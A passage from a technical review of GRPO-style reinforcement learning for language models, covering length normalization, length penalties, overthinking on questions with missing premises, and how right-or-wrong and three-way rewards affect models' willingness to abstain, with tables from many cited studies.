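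When a model starts failing a problem it used to solve reliably, GRPO can correct this once failures reappear in the problem's groups. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this correction relative to the updates from evenly split groups, although none of these experiments tested whether it reduces forgetting. In a single pass through a large training set, the model does not see the problem again, so this correction never happens.

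Qin and colleagues therefore set aside about 2% of the training prompts for reviewing solved problems. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.3% with ordinary GRPO to 64.1%. On a validation set, the number of problems that the model had once solved but now got wrong fell from about 190 to 155, while the number it had ever solved stayed at about 500. Better retention may not explain the whole benchmark gain, because reviewing a random selection of earlier problems, solved or not, raised the average score to 62.9%.

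## How long the model keeps trying

A checker that grades only the final answer gives a 500-token solution the same score as a 15,000-token one, but training can still change how long the model's answers are. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, argue that part of this growth comes from a flaw in GRPO's formula, which divides each answer's contribution by its length.

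### Dividing by answer length

The original formula averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. Let $L_i$ be the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $s_i$ the direction that makes the whole answer more likely, which is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The update from a group is then

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{L_i}\, s_i.$$

The update formulas in earlier sections left out the factor $1/L_i$, which is the same as assuming that all answers are equally long.

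In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each wrong answer has a standardized advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, dividing by length gives them advantages of −0.001 and −0.00025 per token. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones, because the longer answer gets a quarter of the penalty per token. Among correct answers it favours short ones, because a 1,000-token answer gets four times as much reinforcement per token as a 4,000-token answer.

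Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the token limit, so both wrong answers get the same penalty. The bias from dividing by response length is separate from group normalization. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source versions of PPO, and it was in use before GRPO existed.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, but this change does not affect the balance between long and short answers within a group.

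Later work supports parts of this account. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers became much longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's per-answer averaging. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar bias in a method based on supervised fine-tuning and traced much of it to training on wrong answers.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes how much the bias matters in GRPO, arguing that correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to an update, so the pull toward shorter correct answers roughly balances the pull toward longer wrong ones. The paper considers the bias more serious in GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. But even if the two pulls balance on average in GRPO, wrong answers can still grow longer while correct ones get shorter, and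 Liu and colleagues saw the clearest difference in the length of wrong answers.

The direction also depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, its shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed it to list fewer objects.

DAPO divides by the total number of tokens instead, which removes the preference for long wrong answers within a group. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that long wrong answers then dominate the update. If four correct answers have 1,000 tokens each and four wrong ones have 4,000 each, the wrong answers carry 80% of the total weight, summed over tokens, compared with 50% under per-answer averaging. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither choice is fully satisfactory. However, the larger weight on long answers matches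 the exact policy gradient, and Dr. GRPO has it too.

### No price on effort

When every attempt in a group fails, the model gets no signal from any of them, whether they ran for 500 tokens or 30,000. An impossible problem therefore doesn't teach the model when to stop, whichever version of the formula the developer uses.

The model can learn about stopping only from other problems. If a long attempt at a hard problem finds the answer that seven shorter ones miss, training reinforces the long attempt, and the model may then persist on problems that have no answer. This is a plausible explanation for wasted effort, but testing it would take an experiment that varied how often persistence led to a correct answer.

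On solvable problems, the token limit somewhat discourages long attempts, because an attempt that runs out of tokens scores 0. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On four benchmarks, an average of 23% of the attempts that ran out of tokens had already reached the correct answer. A model that learned to stop sooner would earn more reward on such problems. But on an impossible problem, an attempt that runs out of tokens scores no worse than one that finishes.

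The model did much of its reasoning after first reaching its final answer: 39.8% when the answer was correct and 42.5% when it was wrong. This extra checking rarely changed the answer. On MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one 96% of the time.

### A small length penalty in a unanimous group

Developers often discourage long answers by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token. Answers of different lengths then get different rewards even when every answer in the group is correct or every answer fails, so such a group gives a training signal based entirely on length.

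Suppose eight answers are all correct and have 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 8,000 tokens. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per token, each reward is $1 - \lambda L_i$, and the standardized advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(\bar L - L_i)}{\lambda \sigma_L + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{\bar L - L_i}{\sigma_L}.$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average length (4,500 tokens), $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the lengths (2,291 tokens), and $\varepsilon$ is the usual tiny constant. The penalty $\lambda$ cancels because it is a common factor in the rewards.

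| Length in tokens | Standardized, any penalty | Mean-centred, 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | Mean-centred, 0.001 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.53 | +0.035 | +0.0035 |
| 2,000 | +1.09 | +0.025 | +0.0025 |
| 4,000 | +0.22 | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| 5,000 | −0.22 | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| 7,000 | −1.09 | −0.025 | −0.0025 |
| 8,000 | −1.53 | −0.035 | −0.0035 |

Subtracting the mean is enough to give the four longest correct answers a negative advantage, and dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages large. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, this group has 4% of the total push of a group split evenly between correct and wrong answers if rewards are only mean-centred, and 87% if they are also divided by the standard deviation. Training then pushes harder against the 8,000-token solution than against a wrong answer in the evenly split group.

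If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the shortest answer still gets an advantage of +1.52 with a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, but only +0.28 with a penalty of 0.00001. The size of the length differences hardly matters, since lengths from 1,100 to 1,800 tokens, 100 apart, would give nearly the same advantages as lengths from 1,000 to 8,000.

If all eight answers are wrong, the rewards are $-\lambda L_i$ and the advantages are the same as if all eight were right, from +1.53 for the shortest answer to −1.53 for the longest. Training therefore favors shorter failures. A model could produce these by recognizing early that it can't solve the problem or by guessing without trying, and the length penalty does not distinguish between the two.

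Some methods try to avoid this by treating wrong answers differently. *ERR+* (2026) penalizes wrong answers that are longer than the group's average but gives short ones no bonus. If training then subtracts the group's mean reward, the short wrong answers in an all-failed group still get positive advantages, because the penalties on the long ones lower that mean. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes leaving out the length penalty on hard questions, or using only DAPO's.

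When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the reward gap between them usually outweighs a small length penalty, but a large penalty can make a correct answer's advantage negative. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers, in which length penalties reduce the correct answers' rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer's advantage falls from +1 to about −0.2, so training makes that correct answer less likely.

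*SmartThinker* (2026) calculates how large the penalty can be before this happens. If $r_i^{\text{len}}$ is the length term, which is zero or negative for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, every correct answer keeps a non-negative advantage as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\text{share of wrong answers}}{\mathrm{mean}(r^{\text{len}}) - \min(r^{\text{len}})}.$$

The largest safe penalty falls to zero as the share of wrong answers does. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same difficulty when 15 of 16 answers are correct, so it requires only the weaker condition that a correct answer of average length keep a non-negative advantage.

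### What happens when training penalizes length

Chang and colleagues showed mathematically that the penalty cancels in all-correct groups, and they used DAPO's dynamic sampling to discard those groups. They also penalized only the tokens after the model first reached its final answer, and only when that answer was correct. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 53% shorter, while its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. The tests had the same 8,192-token limit, so part of the accuracy gain probably comes from answers that now finish within it.

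When Chang and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, raising the penalty from 0.0002 to 0.0005 per token shortened answers further but lowered accuracy. The arithmetic predicts this for a run that includes mixed groups, where the penalty does not cancel. DAPO reached a given answer length in far fewer steps than GRPO, but Chang and colleagues attribute this to its penalty on overlong answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding all-correct groups.

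A length penalty can also ruin a model. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with standard GRPO, using groups of 16 and several different rewards. The table shows accuracy and answer length on MATH-500 after 1,200 steps, or 1,000 for the plain right-or-wrong reward.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
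| Right or wrong only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Length penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus for short correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Answers became 26% shorter with the plain reward, so GRPO does not always make answers longer. This model already wrote long answers before training, and the 8,192-token training limit favored shorter ones.

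Lee and colleagues blame the collapses mainly on length penalties for wrong answers, and report that all eight configurations with such penalties collapsed. Their formulas make this hard to accept, because four of the rewards they list don't penalize wrong answers for being long. Three give longer wrong answers a higher score, and the fourth gives every wrong answer −1. All four favour short correct answers, as does the fixed bonus under which one of two runs collapsed.

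All-correct groups may therefore have caused more of the damage. At a 95% pass rate, all 16 answers are correct in 44% of groups, and standardizing turns the length differences within those groups into full-sized advantages. A standardized advantage in a group of 16 can never exceed 3.87, although Lee and colleagues describe these advantages as growing without limit when the answers have similar lengths. They did not repeat the runs without dividing by the standard deviation, so the division's share of the damage is unknown.

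### Normalizing each reward separately

Standardizing enlarges other small rewards in the same way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training a model to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one answer in a group earns any reward, standardizing gives it the same score whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. One run with these fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Divergence isn't inevitable, since another model trained normally after the researchers added a control on length.

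One remedy is to standardize each kind of reward separately before adding them up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, calculate one advantage for correctness and another for length or format, then combine them with weights chosen by the developer:

$$A_i = w_1 A_i^{\text{correct}} + w_2 A_i^{\text{length}}.$$

They then normalize over the whole batch, which leaves the balance between groups unchanged. In the all-correct group above, the correctness advantages are zero and the length advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53. With a weight of 0.1, the length advantages contribute +0.15 to −0.15, compared with 1.00 for correctness in an evenly split group. The developer can therefore control how much length matters, but the length advantages are still the same whether the answers differ by 100 tokens or 1,000.

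Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, also preserves differences that are lost when the rewards are summed first. Suppose a group has two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of +1 whether it earned one reward or both, while GDPO gives it +1 for one reward and +2 for both. *BalCapRL* (2026) makes a similar argument for image captions, where two captions with the same total can have different strengths.

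Over five runs on a tool-use task, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did as well as GDPO on correctness but failed to learn the format, possibly because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, the division enlarges the differences in format, which may have helped here. However, *What Broke & Why* lists GDPO among the ideas that failed in its own runs.

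Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that weighting the rewards doesn't always work when one is much easier to earn than another, because the model may still optimize for the easy one. They recommend giving the easy reward only to answers that earn the hard one. If short answers earn a length reward only when they are correct, a group of all-wrong answers again has identical rewards, so it no longer trains the model to fail quickly or teaches it anything about when to give up.

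### Questions with a missing premise

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how long trained models keep working on questions that have no answer. They removed a necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and compared the models' responses to the altered and original versions. A model counted as abstaining if it pointed out that information was missing and either asked for it or declined to answer.

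| Model | Tokens, original problem | Tokens, premise missing | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The first two models are not reasoning models, and a missing premise did not make their responses longer. The four reasoning models wrote 2 to 4.5 times as much when a premise was missing. Of those four, only o1 abstained more often than the non-reasoning models.

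In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average in the second paragraph of its reasoning. It then kept revisiting the question and trying out assumptions. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning did too little to discourage long responses, but they did not test this. They compared finished models that differ in many ways, so their results cannot show that group normalization is the cause. The distilled Qwen model learned its long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text. In a further test, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas made it give longer answers and abstain less often. A model can therefore pick up the habit without group-relative training of its own.

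In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in five reasoning models on harder problems. When a premise was missing, the models asked for it in 19% to 34% of cases. When they didn't ask, their reasoning was up to 2.6 times as long as on complete problems. Telling them they could ask raised the rate to 44–56%, and the models that asked then usually reasoned less than they did on complete problems. Part of the wasted effort therefore depends on whether the model treats asking as an acceptable response.

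In this study, when DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 failed to ask, they recognized the need to ask in only 19% to 28% of cases. This is much lower than Fan and colleagues' 95.5%, partly because doubt about solvability alone did not count, and because the researchers checked only the first ten steps of long responses.

Not every defective question leads to long reasoning. When Huang and colleagues removed the question and left only the background facts, the models usually invented a goal and put in about as much effort as on a complete problem. Models can also stop too soon. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Shojaee and colleagues in which effort rose with a problem's complexity up to a point, then fell even though the models had tokens left.

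More recent models have also tended to keep going. *Relay-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 chains of problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. No model abandoned a chain because it could not solve a step. The problems were hard but solvable, and the benchmark gave no credit for abstaining. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest readable final answers of the three, but only one of those answers was wrong.

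Rewarding shorter reasoning may help models with ill-posed questions, as the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) indicates. One possible reason is that when the checker marks every attempt in a group wrong, a length term that rewards the shortest failure gives an early "this cannot be solved" a higher advantage than a long attempt, though it would favor a quick guess just as much.

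## Why right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention

A plain right-or-wrong reward gives "I don't know" a 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never earns less than abstaining, however small the chance of success. The reward also doesn't depend on length, so a model gains nothing by stopping early to say that a problem cannot be solved. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit Kalai and colleagues with the argument that such grading rewards language models for guessing confidently.

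### What an abstention earns in a group

In a group of eight with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of +1.73, while the wrong answers and the abstention each get −0.58. With mean-centring alone, the abstention gets −0.25.

If the group instead contains seven wrong answers and one abstention, all eight responses receive the same reward, so training does not reinforce the abstention even if it was the best possible response.

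An abstention can never have a positive advantage under this reward, because its reward is always the lowest in its group and so cannot be above the group's average. The table shows the expected advantage of a sampled abstention in a group of eight, depending on how likely each of the other seven answers is to be correct.

| Chance that each other answer is correct | Chance of a negative advantage | Average advantage, standardized | Average advantage, mean-centred |
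|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 30% | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | 87% | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 99% | −0.93 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | −2.09 | −0.79 |

Right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstaining most on problems the model can usually solve, where abstaining is a mistake. They don't discourage it on impossible problems, where abstaining would be right, but updates from one problem also change how the model responds to others. "I don't know" is nearly the same text on every problem, while wrong answers vary, so discouraging it on solvable problems probably makes it less likely on impossible ones too. The impossible problems provide no signal to counteract this.

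Training can still make abstention more likely indirectly, because when it lowers the probability of a common wrong answer, some of that probability may shift to abstaining. But abstaining never receives a higher reward than a different guess would.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on 19,200 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The table shows the results on separate questions from the same dataset.

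| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Both models stopped abstaining altogether, and they also never abstained on three other question sets. Llama still gave fewer wrong answers than before, because it got so many more right. Qwen had previously abstained more often than Llama, and its wrong answers rose by 18.5 points while its correct ones rose by 14.0.

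This loss of abstention can be hard to reverse. When Gao and colleagues followed this training with a second stage that rewarded abstention on questions the model kept failing, Llama's abstention rate stayed at zero. The model no longer produced any abstentions for the new reward to reinforce.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied the same loss in mathematics. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but that reply scored 0 on these problems.

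The refusal test used competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact, making one vague, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive positive integers starting with 1, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Without the words "starting with 1", the erased number could have many values, but a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

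The researchers used 246 of these altered problems, which people had verified, and 600 unanswerable word problems from the existing UMWP dataset. They also used SelfAware, a set of 1,032 factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located.

Refusal rates fell for all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the trained model refused less than 10% of the time. However, the models were not good at refusing before training, so training removed a habit that was already weak. The test also counts only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box as a refusal, so a model that pointed out the missing fact and then gave a number would count as answering.

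Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which a refusal scored 1 and any other response scored 0. The reward still had only two values, but abstaining could now earn the higher one. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture.

| Model | Refused, UMWP | Refused, SelfAware | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
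| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the models learned to refuse most of the unanswerable problems. On three other mathematics benchmarks, no model lost more than 4 points. The losses on AMC23 were larger, at 7 to 10 points, but that set has only 40 problems, which the researchers ran eight times each. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost the most there, but it hardly ever refused even unanswerable mathematics problems, so excessive caution cannot explain its loss. The loss could be due to chance or to the smaller number of solvable training problems.

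That model probably learned so little because it almost never refused during training, and so almost never earned the reward for refusing. With 30% unanswerable problems, it refused about 90% of the time. Larger shares reduced other models' accuracy on solvable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. A share of 1% had little effect on any model.

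Some of the accuracy loss may come from faulty labels. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems. Some were still solvable, and training on those rewards the model for refusing questions it should answer.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, since refusals rose on factual questions even though the training problems were all mathematical. The SelfAware result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the tests included no answerable factual questions, and a model that had started refusing most factual questions would score just as well. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses a better test of this, pairing unanswerable problems with answerable ones and also scoring whether the model gives the correct reason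 for abstaining.

### Is the reward or the normalization to blame?

Shi and colleagues trained with PPO and sampled one answer per problem, so they had no group average or standard deviation to normalize rewards with. Refusals still fell. Models can therefore learn to abstain less even without group normalization.

PPO also discourages abstention, but it uses a value network's prediction instead of a group mean. With the settings they used, and ignoring the KL penalty, an abstention gets an advantage of −0.25 if the value network predicts a reward of 0.25, the same as in the mean-centred group of eight above. On a problem the model never solves, PPO can still slightly discourage abstaining, while GRPO gives no signal.

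Mean-centring does not cause the drop in abstention either, because subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Gao and colleagues saw abstention on Natural Questions fall to zero even after ordinary supervised training on correct answers, which uses no rewards. If every training example has an answer, a model can learn from that alone to always give one.

The opposite test keeps GRPO's normalization and changes the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* describes GRPO runs that kept the division by the standard deviation and used a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. All three rewards tested gave credit for correct abstentions, and one of them measured only correctness. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 points on average.

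| Training method | Score for abstaining | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one answer per problem | Always 0 | 30% → 8% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UMWP) |
| GRPO | Always 0 | 32.5% → 0% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Natural Questions) |
| PPO, one answer per problem | 1 on unanswerable problems | 30% → 85% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UMWP) |
| GRPO | Credit on unanswerable problems | Up 17.5 points (average of four models) |

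In these four cases, models abstain less often when abstaining earns no reward and more often when it earns some, whether or not training uses groups. The experiments use different data and tests, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not whether normalization changes its size.

Dividing by the standard deviation could speed up the loss of abstention, because it makes the average advantages of an abstention in the first table 2.1 to 2.8 times as negative. But it at least doubles every update in a mixed group, so most of this effect comes from a larger step size rather than a special penalty on abstaining.

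No published experiment seems to have measured how changing only the normalization affects abstention under a right-or-wrong reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* changes the normalization one step at a time but reports only accuracy. Bereket and Leskovec isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation but measure stated confidence. Che and colleagues compare normalizations on a small model that decides only whether to answer, but they use a three-way reward that penalizes wrong answers. They also trained full language models on that reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and these models stopped answering questions they could still solve.

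A direct test would be to train three copies of one model on the same solvable problems, one with GRPO, one with Dr. GRPO and one with a learned baseline, and then count each copy's refusals on unanswerable problems. The learning rates would need adjusting so that the updates are about equally large. Until someone runs this test, the best-supported view is that the reward and the choice of problems determine whether abstention falls, and that normalization affects at most how fast it falls.

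### How often reasoning models abstain

The pattern also appears in finished models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright, such as those with false premises or missing information. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, but a carefully written system prompt helped.

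*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* reports a similar gap between reasoning models and ordinary versions of the same models. All the reasoning models abstained less accurately than a group of 83 people, even though their prompt included a warning that information might be missing. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, because some of the reasoning models learned by imitating another model's text.

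*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports AbstentionBench scores for three leading models of late 2025. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have.

| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Unclear intent | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Subjective question | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
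| Missing information (UMWP) | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Possibly outdated knowledge | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

The models recognized famous open questions far more reliably than word problems with missing information, which they answered about a third of the time instead of abstaining. They never abstained on an answerable problem in that set, so their only mistakes about when to abstain were answers to unanswerable problems. Small differences between the models mean little. The UMWP percentages are consistent with a sample of 53 unanswerable problems, which would make GPT-5.2's lead three problems. In an earlier check, the model that judged the responses agreed with human annotators only 82.3% of the time.

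Models also answer too readily when they lack the knowledge. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark that scores a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. When it launched, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, so the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

A high abstention rate is not always a good sign. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested the effect of adding "Unknown" as an answer option. On a set of logic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it 42.4% of the time and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%, so many of these abstentions replaced correct answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model chose "Unknown" only 1.4% of the time.

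## Rewarding abstention when scores are standardized

A three-way reward can reinforce "I don't know" because, unlike a right-or-wrong reward, it scores a wrong answer below an abstention. It usually gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses the penalty $\lambda$.

### When an answer is worth the risk

If the model's answer would be right with probability $q$, answering earns $q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when

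$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Che and colleagues credit this rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for systems that sort inputs into categories. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.82 for a penalty of 4.5, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9.

The penalty also creates a training signal on problems the model always fails. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention now scores highest, and standardizing gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. An impossible problem can then teach the model to abstain, but only if the model already abstains occasionally. At an abstention rate of 6%, 39% of groups of eight on such a problem contain both wrong answers and abstentions. That share falls to 8% at an abstention rate of 1%, and to zero if the model never abstains.

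Out-of-reach problems produce the same groups, so the model also learns to stop trying on problems it might have learned to solve later.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the three-way reward with a penalty of 1 and standardized advantages. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table shows averages over the four sets.

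| Model and test | Training reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with documents | None (untrained) | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| | Right or wrong | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| | Three-way | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no documents | None (untrained) | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% |
| | Right or wrong | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% |
| | Three-way | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |

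Wrong answers fell sharply in both cases. Llama also gave more correct answers than before training, though fewer than with the right-or-wrong reward. Qwen gave fewer correct answers than before training.

Llama trained with the three-way reward abstained selectively. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong on nearly all of them. On GSM8K, which was far from its training data, the three-way version abstained on only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the untrained model's 83.0%.

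Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer discourages abstention. With their reward, this is true only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.625, so the abstention has an advantage of +0.90. Abstaining is also the right choice under Chow's rule, since only one of the model's seven attempts is correct.

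### How standardizing erases the penalty

Standardizing removes the size of the gap between two rewards, so the size of the penalty has no effect in a group with only two kinds of outcome. It matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Che and colleagues work out what happens once a model abstains almost all the time. A typical group that gives any signal then has one answer and $G-1$ abstentions. The answer gets $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is correct and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Its average advantage is

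$$\text{standardized: } \sqrt{G-1}\,(2q-1), \qquad \text{mean-centred: } \frac{G-1}{G}\,\bigl[q - \lambda(1-q)\bigr].$$

The mean-centred version changes sign at Chow's threshold, but the standardized version does so at 1/2. With a penalty of 4.5, a model should answer only if it is at least 82% likely to be right. If it is right 70% of the time, it loses an average of 0.65 points per answer, yet standardized training encourages it to answer. Penalties below 1 produce the opposite error. With a penalty of 1/3, any answer with more than a 25% chance of being right is worthwhile, but standardized training discourages a rare answer with a 40% chance.

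In large groups, the intended threshold applies again once the model answers more than about once per group. When the model's chance of answering a question correctly is between 0.5 and 0.82, training lowers the answer rate if it is high and raises it if it is very low. The rate settles at around one answer per group, so it depends more on the group size than on the penalty. The model still abstains most of the time, so the lost penalty leads to occasional bad answers rather than constant guessing.

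Small groups distort the threshold more. In groups of eight with a penalty of 4.5, the threshold never rises above about 0.71, however often the model answers. On a question with a 75% chance of success, standardized training therefore always favours answering, even though each answer loses 0.375 points on average. This happens because some groups contain only correct answers and abstentions, whose rewards differ by just 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that difference as large as it would make a gap of 4.5.

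Che and colleagues confirmed the effect of rare answers using data from Qwen2.5-1.5B, but trained only a four-parameter rule that decides whether the model answers. When answers were rare, changing the penalty between 1, 4 and 9 made no difference. The answer rate below which this happened fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4.

The evidence for full models is indirect. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with +1 for correct answers, −1 for wrong ones, and one of three rewards for abstaining: −0.5, 0 or +0.5. By Chow's rule, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. Its abstention rate on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and 33.7% as the abstention reward increased, so the size of the reward still had some effect.

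*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) repeated this comparison with three models and three question sets, and found much less change. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, the share changed in the wrong direction, with Llama answering 45.5% of the questions at the highest reward for abstaining and 38.2% at the lowest. A weak response would be expected if standardizing removes most of the reward's size, but neither study included the same comparison without the division.

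### Collapse into abstention

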